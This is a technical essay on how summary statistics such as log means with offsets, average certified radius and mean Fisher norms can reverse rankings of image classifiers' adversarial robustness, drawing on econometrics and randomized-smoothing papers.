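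Clipping replaces every value below c with c and leaves the others unchanged, while adding c raises every value. Here are the resulting base-10 logs for c = 10⁻⁶.

| Value x | After adding c | After clipping at c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.00 | −6 |
| 10⁻⁸ | −5.996 | −6 |
| 10⁻⁶ | −5.70 | −6 |
| 10⁻⁵ | −4.96 | −5 |
| 10⁻³ | −3.00 | −3 |

Adding c and clipping at c differ most at x = c, where adding c doubles the value and raises its log10 by 0.30. If two models' clipped log means differ by more than 0.30, adding the same c therefore gives the same ranking. Clipping leaves values above c unchanged, and a reader can interpret a clipped value as "c or less". But it makes all values below c equal, while adding c keeps them in order.

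Clipping doesn't solve the problem of choosing c, since a zero still becomes log c. Lowering c also reduces the logs used for values between the old and new c. The log mean falls by the area under the empirical distribution curve between these two points, drawn on a log axis. This area is at least the share of zeros times the log of the factor by which c fell.

Some researchers replace only the zeros with c. This leaves the positive values unchanged, but if some of them are below c, the zeros will rank above them.

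### Chen and Roth's results

Economists have studied this problem in detail because many of their outcomes, such as earnings, patents and hours worked, are often zero. The most general results come from Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*. They consider a treatment, such as a training programme, and write Y(1) for a person's outcome with the treatment and Y(0) for the outcome without it. Researchers often transform the outcome with a function m that resembles the logarithm for large values but is finite at zero, such as log(1 + y), and estimate the average effect

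θ(a) = E[m(aY(1)) − m(aY(0))],

where a sets the units, for example a = 100 to convert dollars to cents.

Proposition 1 assumes that the transformation m is continuous and never decreases, that m(y)/log(y) approaches 1 as y grows, that the treatment changes the probability of a zero, and that the logs of the positive outcomes have finite averages. Under these conditions, multiplying the outcome by a suitable factor a, which amounts to changing its units, can give the effect θ any positive size. The effect goes to zero as a goes to zero, and its size grows without limit as a grows. θ therefore can't be interpreted as a percentage change, because a percentage change is the same whether the outcome is measured in dollars or cents.

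A remark in the paper extends this to the offset. Since

log(1 + aY) = log a + log(1/a + Y),

and log a cancels in the difference, changing the units by a factor a is the same as using the offset c = 1/a. A researcher can therefore get an effect of any size by choosing c.

Chen and Roth study causal effects, but their algebra also applies to comparisons of classifiers because the proof uses only the averages and the shares of zeros. If Y(1) is an image's value under model A and Y(0) is its value under model B, then θ is the difference between the models' mean transformed values. Chen and Roth also derive the zero-share rule: multiplying outcomes by a large factor a changes θ by about log a times the change in the share of non-zero outcomes.

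Significance tests don't protect against this. Chen and Roth show that as the offset shrinks towards zero, the t-statistic for a regression estimate of the effect approaches the t-statistic for the difference in the share of non-zero values. In the example with models A and B, 500 independent images per model give a t-statistic of about +11 at c = 10⁻⁶, which strongly favours B. The t-statistic is about −1 at c = 10⁻¹² and approaches −11 as c goes to zero, which strongly favours A.

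Chen and Roth checked how much this matters in published work. They found 17 papers since 2018 in the *American Economic Review* that used the inverse hyperbolic sine, ln(y + √(y² + 1)), which behaves like a logarithm for large y and is 0 at zero. Ten of the papers had public data. Multiplying the outcome by 100 before the transformation changed the estimated effect by more than 100% in five of the ten, and by less than 10% in three, where the treatment hardly affected the share of zeros. In one of the ten, a study of job seekers, the estimate rose from 0.201 to 0.453, an increase of 0.252. The treatment had raised the share of non-zero outcomes by 0.055, so the rule predicts an increase of 0.055 × ln 100 = 0.253.

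None of the ten estimates changed sign, so the evidence is stronger for exaggerated or understated effects than for reversals. A reversal requires the zeros and the positive values to favour different sides, as in the example.

### The trilemma, and a way out for paired images

One might hope to find a better transformation. Chen and Roth prove that when outcomes can be zero, no measure of the effect has all three of these properties:

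- It is an average over individuals of some non-constant function of Y(1) and Y(0) that never falls when Y(1) rises.
- The function does not depend on the units.
- The distributions of Y(1) and Y(0) are enough to calculate it, without knowing which values belong to the same individual.

The mean of log(x + c) lacks the second property. The ratio of arithmetic means lacks the first, because it is not an average of individual effects. In the example, A's mean is 0.08/0.001 = 80 times B's, whatever the units.

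In economics, giving up the third property is a problem because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the treatment. Researchers comparing two classifiers can run both on every image, so they don't need this property. For instance, the share of images on which A has the lower value (20% in the example) is an average over images and doesn't depend on units or offsets.

Another option is to average the log ratio over the images where both values are positive. *Logs with zeros?* lists the corresponding effect among its alternatives for economists, who can usually only calculate bounds for it. For classifiers, it can be calculated directly. In the example, A's values are 100 times B's on the 80% of images where both are positive.

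### Other objections to the offset

*Why Transform Y?* (Mullahy and Norton, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion for regression models of outcomes such as health spending. Theory generally gives no value for the constant, yet the choice has a very large effect on the estimates. At one extreme of the constant, the estimated effects approach those of a regression on the raw values. At the other, they approach a rescaled version of those from a regression on whether the outcome is zero. In the paper's simulations, regressions on raw values, Poisson regressions and two-part models, which treat zeros and positive values separately, all gave correct effects.

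Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, show that coefficients from regressions of log(1 + y) can have the wrong sign on average. They re-estimated results from six finance papers with log(1 + y) and with Poisson regression, which models the arithmetic mean and accepts zeros. The two methods gave opposite signs for three of the six papers.

Adding a constant before taking logs remains common. Bellégo, Benatia and Pape (2025), in *Dealing with Logs and Zeros in Regression Models*, reviewed the *American Economic Review* from 2016 to 2020. Nearly 40% of empirical papers used logs, 36% of those had to deal with zeros, and 48% of the papers dealing with zeros added a constant. Bellégo and colleagues replace the fixed constant with an amount proportional to each observation's predicted mean, and repeat the regression until the estimates stop changing.

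Their method estimates the ratio of arithmetic means, as does Poisson regression when the only explanatory variable is which of two models produced the value. Both remove the arbitrary constant, but neither estimates a typical ratio between values. A researcher who took logs because a few large values dominated the arithmetic mean would face that problem again.

A finite result for zero can still depend heavily on the constant. Parulekar and Liu score probability estimates with a loss that includes a small shift ε, so that an estimate of zero gets a finite penalty. When the loss's parameter α is 2, the penalty for estimating zero when the true probability is q is q/ε − ln(1 + q/ε). If ε is much smaller than q, making it ten times smaller makes the penalty about ten times larger. They therefore give a rule for choosing ε, which by default is 0.01 times the smallest true probability in the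 test, divided by a factor that allows for large relative errors.

### The case for a fixed small offset

Zauner, Guidolin and Spitschan (2025), in *How to Deal With Darkness*, defend adding an offset to data from wearable light sensors. Light levels range from 0 lux at night to more than 100,000 lux in daylight, and the sensor's manufacturer specifies a lower measurement limit of 1 lux. A reading of zero therefore means "too dark to measure", and differences far below 1 lux have little meaning. Zauner and colleagues recommend an offset near this limit and use 0.1 lux.

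They fitted smooth curves to one day of readings from a participant and from a rooftop sensor. With an offset of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the zeros were so far below the other values on the log scale that the curve overshot the data around the times when darkness began and ended. With an offset of 0.1, the curve fitted well apart from small deviations at those times. Dropping the zeros also gave an acceptable curve but discarded much of the night's data. A fourth model used the Tweedie distribution, which allows both zeros and continuous positive values, so it needed no offset.

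The documentation of LightLogR, a software package for such data, shows how much the treatment of zeros can change a simple average. In one data set, the arithmetic mean is 426 lux and the median is 9.4 lux. The geometric mean is 46.6 lux if zeros are left out, but 5.6 lux if the software adds 0.1 to every reading before taking logs and subtracts it from the result. These figures imply that about a third of the readings are zero. By the same arithmetic, adding 0.001 instead would give a geometric mean of roughly 1 lux.

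This defence works because the sensor has a known limit and smaller differences don't matter for the research question. It supports choosing c = 0.1 over c = 10⁻¹⁶. The results still depend on c, however, and Zauner and colleagues say researchers must report the exact value they added. An offset of 10⁻¹² for Fisher norms has no such justification if the software rounds everything below about 10⁻⁷ to zero.

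### A cap at exp(−250)

Webb and colleagues needed a floor for a different reason, since multi-level splitting never finishes if no failure exists. When they plotted the results, they clipped estimates below their cutoff of exp(−250) to that value.

The plot showed the median failure probability and the 25th and 75th percentiles for 50 test images and three perturbation sizes as an MNIST network underwent robustness training. A separate plot showed the share of images at the cap. An image above the cap has at least one known failure, so this share is an estimated upper limit on the share of fully robust images. Webb and colleagues compared this estimate with the share that a formal method could certify as robust, which is a lower limit.

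Suppose 15 of the 50 images have no failures, and someone lowers the cap from exp(−250) to exp(−500). The natural log of each of these 15 values falls by 250, so the log mean falls by 0.3 × 250 = 75. The geometric mean becomes more than 10³² times smaller, although the network and the images are the same. The median doesn't change, because the middle two values are above the old cap.

If 30 of the 50 images were at the cap, the median would equal the cap and change with it. The lower quartile reaches the cap earlier, once about a quarter of the images are there. For very robust networks, the share of images at the cap is therefore more informative than the median.

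### Alternatives to a single offset

The first step is to remove zeros that come only from the computation. Taking small probabilities directly from softmax, using the formula from Barron and colleagues, or switching to 64-bit arithmetic can recover positive values for many probabilities that were rounded to zero. A better sampler can do the same for failure probabilities that were estimated as zero.

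A table can report the share of remaining zeros separately from the geometric mean of the positive values. In the example, A has 20% zeros and a geometric mean of 0.1, and B has no zeros and a geometric mean of 0.001. Readers can then see that A is better on some images and much worse on the rest.

The geometric mean of the positive values can mislead on its own, because it covers different images for different models. Suppose a model has the values 10⁻⁸, 0.01 and 0.01, with a geometric mean of 0.0001. If retraining reduces the smallest value to zero, the model has improved, but this mean rises to 0.01. Comparing two models only on images where both have positive values avoids this, as long as the table also gives the number of images left out.

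A floor based on the measurement's precision suits values that are too small to detect. With N random draws per image, the floor could be 3/N, and with 32-bit rounding of 1 − p it could be 6 × 10⁻⁸. If two models have different floors, both models' values need to be clipped at the higher one. Otherwise the model measured more precisely gets credit for small values that the other model might also have.

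A censored model goes further and estimates how far below the floor the hidden values lie. It usually assumes that the logs are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let yᵢ be the log of a measured value, ℓ the log of the floor and n₀ the number of images below it. The method chooses μ and σ to maximise

Σ ln[φ((yᵢ − μ)/σ)/σ] + n₀ ln Φ((ℓ − μ)/σ),

where the sum covers the measured images, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. Each hidden image contributes only the probability of being below the floor, so its exact value isn't needed.

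Suppose the median is 10⁻⁴ and 20% of images are below a floor of 10⁻⁶. If the logs are normal, the 20th percentile lies 0.84 standard deviations below the median, so the censored estimates are μ = −4 and σ = 2/0.84 = 2.4 orders of magnitude. Clipping at the floor would give a log mean of −3.7, making the geometric mean nearly twice as large. The censored estimate is better if the values below the floor follow the same normal curve, but Chen and Roth warn that such assumptions about shape are often hard to justify. The censored estimate is meaningless for exact zeros, which have no hidden positive value.

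The simplest check is to repeat the comparison with several offsets and report where the ranking changes. In the example, B is better for every offset above 10⁻¹¹. If the measurement can't distinguish values below 10⁻⁷ from zero, no offset at or above that floor would change the result. If the measurement is reliable down to 10⁻³⁰, the ranking depends on how much a zero should count, and the table should show results for offsets on both sides of 10⁻¹¹. For small offsets, a plot of the difference against the log of the offset is a straight line whose slope is the difference in the share of zeros.

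## Which images should count most

The offset determines how much a zero counts. The summaries also weight positive values differently, as their derivatives show. Suppose one image's value x rises by a small amount dx while the other n − 1 values stay the same.

| Summary | Change when one value x rises by dx |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | dx/n |
| Mean of natural logs | dx/(nx) |
| Harmonic mean H | H² dx/(nx²) |
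| Median (n odd) | dx for the middle image, 0 for the others |
| Share of images above a threshold | 0, unless x crosses the threshold |

On the log scale, the same absolute change therefore counts a thousand times as much at 0.001 as at 1.

Suppose a network has a failure probability of 1 on 99 images and 10⁻³⁰ on one image. The arithmetic mean is 0.99, but the geometric mean is 0.5, because the one safe image halves it. Lowering that image's failure probability to 10⁻⁶⁰ would halve the geometric mean again but would prevent only one failure in 10³² trials. Halving the failure probability of each of the other 99 images would lower the geometric mean by almost the same amount and would prevent half of all failures.

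For failure probabilities, the log mean gives weight to further gains on images that are already very safe. For adversarial distances, where small values are bad, it gives the most weight to the most vulnerable images, because an extra 0.01 of distance raises the log mean most when the distance is small.

More generally, averaging h(x) instead of x multiplies each image's weight by the slope of h at x. This matters even when nobody takes a log, because the formula for a robustness measure may already contain a transformation. Certified radii from randomized smoothing are the best-studied example.

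### The average certified radius

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves that the certified radius for an image is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), where p_A is the network's accuracy on noisy copies of the image and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If p_A is 0.5 or less, the radius counts as zero.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, compared networks by their average certified radius, the arithmetic mean of these radii. They wanted a single number because two networks are hard to compare when their certified accuracy curves cross. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should stop using this average. They reviewed 13 papers on randomized smoothing from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Nine reported the average certified radius,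 and seven of those claimed state-of-the-art results without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

Their main objection concerns the slope of the inverse normal function. A small rise in p_A increases the radius by σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)) times that rise, where φ is the standard normal density.

| p_A | Radius, in units of σ | Slope, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 5.7 |
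| 0.99 | 2.33 | 38 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 297 |
| 0.99993 | 3.81 | about 3,600 |

The same small gain in p_A therefore adds about 1,400 times as much radius at the bottom of the table as at the top. With the usual 100,000 noisy copies per image, Sun and colleagues calculate that raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 lifts the radius from 2.3σ to 3.0σ. Raising it from 0 to 0.76 adds just as much. (The radius at 0.999 is slightly below the table's 3.09 because the procedure uses a lower confidence limit for p_A.)

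Zhai and colleagues had already found that this slope made the gradients explode when they trained directly on the radius. To prevent this, they stopped rewarding increases in an image's radius beyond a limit. A low limit reduced accuracy at large radii. They chose a limit corresponding to 4σ, which is more than anyone can certify with 100,000 copies, so it hardly reduced the emphasis on easy images.

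The number of noisy copies caps certified radii near 3.8σ, so they are not heavy-tailed. Cohen and colleagues give the cap for n copies as σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), where α is the allowed error probability. In a test set of 10,000 images, no single image can add more than 0.00038σ to the average, so the uneven weights come from converting probabilities into radii rather than from a few extreme images.

### A constant classifier that beats a better one

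Sun and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing two classifiers, with σ = 1, on a test set split evenly between two classes. The first classifier always gives the same answer, so it is right on half of the images at any noise level. The second has p_A = 0.9 on every image. Which one has the larger average radius depends on the number of noisy copies.

| Noisy copies per image | Constant classifier | Classifier with p_A = 0.9 |
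|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

Above 200 copies, the constant classifier always wins. With 100,000 copies its average is 1.9, while the other classifier's can never exceed 1.28.

The number of copies varies in practice. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, a 2026 paper, certifies with 200 copies, which would limit every radius to 1.8σ at 99.9% confidence.

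Sun and colleagues also prove that a constant classifier's average radius can be made arbitrarily large by using enough copies per image. With K classes, a classifier that always predicts the most common class is right on at least 1/K of the images, and its radius on those images grows without limit, though extremely slowly, as the number of copies increases. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, a constant classifier with σ = 1 would have an average radius of only 0.38 with 100,000 copies per image. It would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ copies per image to reach 0.844, the best average radius in the paper.

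Adding more noise would inflate the score faster. A constant classifier ignores the image, so its average radius would be 3.8 at σ = 10. Comparing networks only at the same σ prevents this inflation.

### Training on the easy images

To test whether a focus on easy images is enough to raise the average, Sun and colleagues modified Gaussian training, the standard method, which simply adds noise to the training images. They made three changes:

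1. Partway through training, they discarded every image whose p_A was below a threshold (0.4 for σ = 1).
2. They sampled the remaining images more often if their approximate certified radius was larger.
3. They replaced random noise with nearby noise of the same length that made the network fail, so that it could keep learning from images it almost always got right.

At σ = 1, the first step removed 42% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The table shows the average certified radius and the certified accuracy at four radii. CAT-RS has the highest average radius of the earlier methods.

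| Training at σ = 1 | Average radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| Gaussian, discarding only | 0.665 | 46.8% | 37.6% | 28.7% | 12.6% |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% |
| Gaussian with all three changes | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% |

The three changes together raised the average by 58%, while accuracy at radius zero fell by 9.5 percentage points. The average is the area under the accuracy curve, so the contribution from each range of radii can be estimated from the published accuracies. Accuracy fell at radii below 0.5, which lowered the average by about 0.02, but rose at larger radii, which added about 0.33.

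Discarding hard images doesn't always harm accuracy at small radii. At σ = 0.5, discarding alone gave 68.4% accuracy at radius zero, compared with 68.7% for Gaussian training in the paper's main comparison. It raised accuracy at every larger radius up to 1.75. The trade-off is sharp when the other changes are added and when the noise is strong.

Earlier methods show a similar trade-off on CIFAR-10. At σ = 1, the five methods that Sun and colleagues tested had accuracies at radius zero between 39.5% and 45.7%, all below Gaussian training. To see which images influenced training most, they also compared the average size of the loss gradient with respect to the network's weights on easy images (p_A above 0.5) and hard ones. At σ = 0.5, the ratio of easy to hard was 0.45 for Gaussian training and 4.28 for CAT-RS. But a higher ratio doesn't always come with a higher average radius. Consistency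 had a higher average radius than SmoothAdv but a lower ratio (0.78 against 1.00).

### Why a radius behaves like a logarithm

The radius is close to a log scale for the failure probability q = 1 − p_A. When q is small, the upper tail of the normal distribution satisfies

q ≈ φ(z)/z, where z = Φ⁻¹(1 − q).

The main term in ln q is −z²/2, so z grows roughly like √(2 ln(1/q)) as the failure probability q shrinks. The slope of the radius with respect to q has size σ/φ(z), or about σ/(zq), and the slope of −ln q has size 1/q. These differ by a factor of about σ/z, and z only rises from 1.3 to 3.8 as q falls from 0.1 to 0.00007, so both scales give most of the weight to images with tiny failure probabilities.

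The constant classifier would therefore also score better on a log scale. Its arithmetic mean failure probability is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the better classifier. But with 100,000 copies, the upper confidence limit for q is 0.00007 on the half of the images that it gets right. Its geometric mean is √(0.00007 × 1), or about 0.008, so it looks 12 times better than the other classifier.

One can also average certified accuracy evenly over probabilities instead of radii. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this to measure how much certified accuracy drops with fewer noisy copies. It converts each radius R into Φ(R/σ), the probability needed to certify it, and averages this drop over probabilities from 0.5 to 1.

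Applying the same weighting to the CIFAR-10 results at σ = 1, with interpolation between the published radii, gives about 30% for Gaussian training and 33% for the version with all three changes. This reduces the modified version's advantage from 58% to about 10%, so most of the apparent improvement depends on measuring robustness by radius.

### The case for large radii

Radii have a practical meaning that logs of failure probabilities lack. A radius of 2 guarantees the answer against perturbations up to twice as long as those covered by a radius of 1. If an attacker's perturbation is equally likely to have any length from 0 to 2.5, the CIFAR-10 network with Gaussian training is certifiably correct about 21% of the time, and the one with all three changes about 29%. For lengths from 0 to 0.5, the figures are 44% and 39%, so which network is better depends on which attacks are likely.

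The average radius isn't always higher for the network with better accuracy at large radii either. In a comparison by Zhai and colleagues at σ = 0.25, their network had 81% accuracy at radius zero and an adversarially trained competitor had 74%. At radius 0.75, the competitor was ahead by 47% to 43%, but their network still had the higher average radius, 0.556 to 0.538.

Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress, because newer methods certify more images at large radii. On ImageNet at σ = 1, CAT-RS matched Gaussian training's 43.6% accuracy at radius zero and beat it at every larger radius in the table. Its higher average (1.071 against 0.875) therefore involved no loss of accuracy at any reported radius.

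Large radii are also useful in a system that combines several networks. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses the noise level separately for each image, because weak noise works best for small radii and strong noise for large ones. In one experiment, the network it uses for large radii comes from the study that criticised the average certified radius.

The paper reports certified accuracy at each radius instead of an average. On CIFAR-10, its main method has lower accuracy than the closest rival at radius zero (70.5% against 76.5%) but higher accuracy at radius 0.5 (45.3% against 39.2%).

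Other researchers still use the average. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) claim state-of-the-art certified accuracy and average certified radius in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. *RRISE* (2026) reports average radii and the distribution of radii.

### The proposed replacement

Sun and colleagues propose reporting the empirical distribution of p_A across images, with each p_A estimated from many noisy copies of the image. They plot this as a curve showing, for each probability p from 0.5 to 1, the share of images with p_A of at least p. They call one network better only if its curve is higher throughout this range, which is the dominance rule applied to p_A.

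The curve also lets readers calculate certified accuracy for a different number of copies without running the network again. In the paper's example, a user with σ = 1 can afford only 100 copies per image and wants 99% confidence at radius 0.5. The steps are:

1. Find the smallest p_A that would be enough to certify a radius of 0.5 with 100 copies, which is 0.81.
2. Read off the share of images with p_A of at least 0.81, which is 31.6% for the network trained with all three changes.

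The expected certified accuracy is therefore 31.6%, compared with 36.5% when using 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence.

For a fixed σ and many copies, this curve is almost the same as the certified accuracy curve with each radius R relabelled as Φ(R/σ). If two networks' certified accuracy curves cross, their relabelled curves cross too, so the proposal often leaves the networks unranked. Gaussian training was best for p_A between 0.5 and about 0.65 at all three noise levels, while the modified version was better only at high p_A. At σ = 0.5, the modified version was the worst method for p_A below 0.75, despite having the highest average radius.

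The distributions of p_A are also hard to compare between noise levels. A p_A of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.32 at σ = 0.25 but 1.28 at σ = 1. Sun and colleagues suggest reporting the best certified accuracy a method achieves at each radius using any σ, with the number of copies and confidence level held fixed.

### Three purposes and their weights

*Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, lists as one of the field's problems the lack of clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes. One criterion for choosing a summary is whether the reader wants to know the expected harm, the robustness of a typical image, or the robustness of the worst images. Three hypothetical networks with failure probabilities on 100 images show how much this choice can matter.

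- X fails with probability 0.01 on every image.
- Y fails with probability 10⁻⁶ on 90 images and 0.05 on the other 10.
- Z fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on 98 images and 0.9 on the other two.

| Summary | X | Y | Z | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.018 | Y |
| Median | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | Z |
| Geometric mean | 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | Z |
| Mean of the worst five images | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.36 | X |

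The arithmetic mean of failure probabilities is the right summary for expected harm because it predicts how often the network will fail. If some kinds of image are more common in use than in the test set, or their failures do more harm, each probability needs a weight proportional to frequency times harm. For example, Y and Z would tie if a failure on either of Z's two weak images did about 28% as much harm as a failure on any other image.

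With deliberate attacks, expected harm also depends on how large the perturbations are likely to be. The average certified radius measures this harm only if every perturbation size up to the largest certifiable radius is equally likely and every failure is equally harmful.

The typical image calls for a median or a geometric mean. Here both favour Z, which fails most often.

A summary should give nearly all the weight to the least robust images when an attacker can choose which image to attack, or when a system has to work for everyone. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition model that has a high average radius but never learns some difficult faces. A low percentile of the distances, the mean of the worst few per cent, or a separate result for each person would reveal this failure. The mean log distance also emphasises small distances, but good results on many other images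 can still outweigh a few bad ones.

The ranking of the two CIFAR-10 networks at σ = 1 also depends on the purpose. The version with all three changes has the higher average radius, 0.844 compared with 0.534 for Gaussian training. Gaussian training has the higher median radius, about 0.05 compared with zero, and leaves fewer images without any correct guarantee, 48.5% compared with 58.0%. With so many zeros, the mean log radius would depend on the offset.

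## Published comparisons in which the summary changes the ranking

Zhang and colleagues report both the mean Fisher norm and the mean of its reciprocal, and the two averages rank ViT-B-16 and ResNet18 in opposite orders on CIFAR-10. The table shows both averages and four other measures for the four networks in that comparison, all adversarially trained. Higher is better for the mean reciprocal, and lower is better in every other column.

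| Network | Mean Fisher norm | Mean reciprocal | Lipschitz constant | CLEVER | Carlini–Wagner success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 0.47 | 2.93 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 0.29 | 1.99 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 0.25 | 1.35 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 0.07 | 1.11 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

The Lipschitz constant here is estimated from the gradient at the image. CLEVER is the largest gradient norm at 100 random points near the image. The last two columns give the share of correctly classified images on which an attack succeeds. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes 20 steps and may change each pixel by up to 8/255.

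VGG16 ranks first on all six measures. ViT-B-16 ranks above ResNet18 on the mean norm, the Lipschitz constant and CLEVER, but below it on the mean reciprocal and both attacks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the mean norm can to some extent replace CLEVER, and the mean reciprocal can replace the Carlini–Wagner attack.

The two averages differ because they emphasise different images. Suppose one network has Fisher norms of 0.01 and 1.5 on two images, and another has 0.02 and 1.2. The first has the higher mean norm (0.76 against 0.61) because of its sensitive image, and the higher mean reciprocal (50 against 25) because of its insensitive one. Like the average certified radius, the mean reciprocal increases mostly when images that are already safe become safer.

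### Reversals between data sets

The same thing happens when Zhang and colleagues compare ResNet18 across data sets. The medical images come from a COVID-19 radiography collection.

| Data set | Mean Fisher norm | Mean reciprocal | Lipschitz constant | CLEVER | Carlini–Wagner success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images | 5.95 | 36.28 | 0.57 | 5.43 | 37.08% | 98.88% |
| ImageNet | 1.11 | 1.44 | 0.17 | 2.29 | 95.24% | 100% |
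| CIFAR-100 | 0.73 | 5.69 | 0.29 | 1.81 | 62.07% | 94.83% |

ResNet18 is least robust on the medical images by the mean norm, but most robust on them by the mean reciprocal. CLEVER gives the same order as the mean norm, and Carlini–Wagner gives the same order as the mean reciprocal. ResNet18 is also least robust on the medical images by the Lipschitz constant, while PGD ranks them in the middle.

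The text says that CIFAR-100 is consistently more robust than the medical images, both on the paper's metrics and on the others. In the table, the mean reciprocal and the Carlini–Wagner attack show the opposite. A further test, which estimates the Fisher norm without access to the network's gradients, also ranks CIFAR-100 as more robust, but the paper reports only the mean norm for this test.

An appendix contains another reversal. ResNet18 has a mean norm of 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.51 on Tiny-ImageNet, so it looks more robust on Tiny-ImageNet. The mean reciprocals are 186.46 and 7.25, so by that measure it looks more robust on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues write that their two metrics agree with the others once MNIST is excluded as an outlier, but this reversal occurs between the two remaining data sets.

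The text and the tables also differ on the ranking of architectures. Zhang and colleagues use upper bounds on the Fisher norm to predict that robustness rises from DenseNet121 through VGG16 and ResNet18 to ViT-B-16, and they call the CIFAR-10 results largely consistent with this. But in the tables VGG16, which they predict to be second worst, is best on every measure. If VGG16 is excluded, the ranking by mean norm matches the predicted order, but the ranking by mean reciprocal does not.

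The two averages sometimes agree. On both CIFAR-100 and the medical images, ViT-B-16 beats ResNet18 by mean norm and by mean reciprocal. The Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate can give a different ranking from the mean reciprocal, as on CIFAR-100, where it is slightly lower against ResNet18 (62.07%) than against ViT-B-16 (65.22%).

### What the averages reveal about individual images

Zhang and colleagues publish averages rather than the norm of each image, but the averages limit what the individual norms can be. The calculations below are not in the paper.

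First, the threshold curves of ResNet18 and ViT-B-16 must cross. If one network's curve were at least as good at every threshold, that network would have the better result on both averages by the dominance rule. ResNet18 therefore has more images than ViT-B-16 above some high threshold and more below some low threshold. The same argument applies to the medical images and CIFAR-100.

Second, the product of the two averages is a lower bound on the ratio of the largest norm to the smallest. This is because the mean norm is at most the largest norm, and the mean reciprocal is at most the reciprocal of the smallest norm. If all images had the same norm, the product would be 1. For VGG16 it is 0.09 × 97,685.6, or about 8,800, so the norms span at least 3.9 orders of magnitude.

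A sharper bound comes from the fact that (x − m)(M − x) is never negative for any norm x between m and M. Dividing by x and rearranging gives

x + mM/x ≤ m + M.

Averaging over the images turns the left side into A + mMR, which is at least 2√(mMAR). Therefore

AR ≤ (m + M)² / (4mM),

and for widely spread values M/m must be at least about 4AR − 2. The last column of the table gives the range from the harmonic mean, 1/R, to the arithmetic mean, A.

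| Network | Product of the averages | Largest norm divided by smallest, at least | Possible geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 11 | 43 | 0.19 to 2.18 |
| ResNet18 | 96 | 380 | 0.0080 to 0.77 |
| ViT-B-16 | 47 | 190 | 0.013 to 0.61 |
| VGG16 | 8,800 | 35,000 | 0.00001 to 0.09 |

The ranges for ResNet18 and ViT-B-16 overlap almost completely, and using both averages together barely narrows them. For example, 499 images with norm 0.7715 and one with norm 0.000016 would match ResNet18's published averages and have a geometric mean of 0.76. The same averages would also result from 499 images with norm 0.0080 and one with norm 381, whose geometric mean is 0.0082. Similar examples exist for ViT-B-16, so ResNet18's geometric mean could be about 70 times lower than ViT-B-16's or nearly 60 times higher.

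Even when the two averages give the same ranking, the geometric mean can give a different one. Suppose one network has a norm of 1 on nine images and 0.001 on the tenth, and another has 0.1 on nine images and 10 on the tenth.

| | First network | Second network | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean norm | 0.90 | 1.09 | First |
| Mean reciprocal | 101 | 9 | First |
| Geometric mean | 0.50 | 0.16 | Second |
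| Median | 1 | 0.1 | Second |

The log mean gives the same ranking for norms and reciprocals, but two arithmetic means that agree are no substitute for it.

If the norms are lognormal, √(A/R) estimates their geometric mean, where A is the mean norm and R is the mean reciprocal. For ResNet18 this gives 0.36 on CIFAR-100, 0.40 on the medical images and 0.88 on ImageNet. The medical images, which ranked last by mean norm and first by mean reciprocal, now rank in the middle, close to CIFAR-100. These estimates depend on the norms being lognormal, and Bosman and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution did not fit the adversarial distances of most adversarially trained networks they tested.

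The published averages also don't determine the medians, where the curves cross, or the number of images on which ResNet18 has the lower norm. A reader could compute all of these from a file that lists the norm for each image on each network.

### How many images decide the result

One image could account for the whole gap between ResNet18 and ViT-B-16. With 500 images, the two models' sums of reciprocal norms differ by (124.61 − 77.36) × 500, or about 23,600. A single ResNet18 image with a norm of 0.00004 contributes that much. In the two-class formula, a logit margin of about 10 and a logit gradient of length 1, neither of them unusual, give such a norm. The mean norms are less sensitive to a single image, because one image would need a norm of about 80 to account for the gap.

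Results for what appears to be the same ResNet18 network also suggest that the mean reciprocal is unstable. One table gives a mean norm of 0.77 and a mean reciprocal of 124.61, while another gives 0.82 and 186.46. The mean norms differ by 6% and the mean reciprocals by 50%. The 50% difference is nearly as large as the 61% gap between ResNet18 and ViT-B-16.

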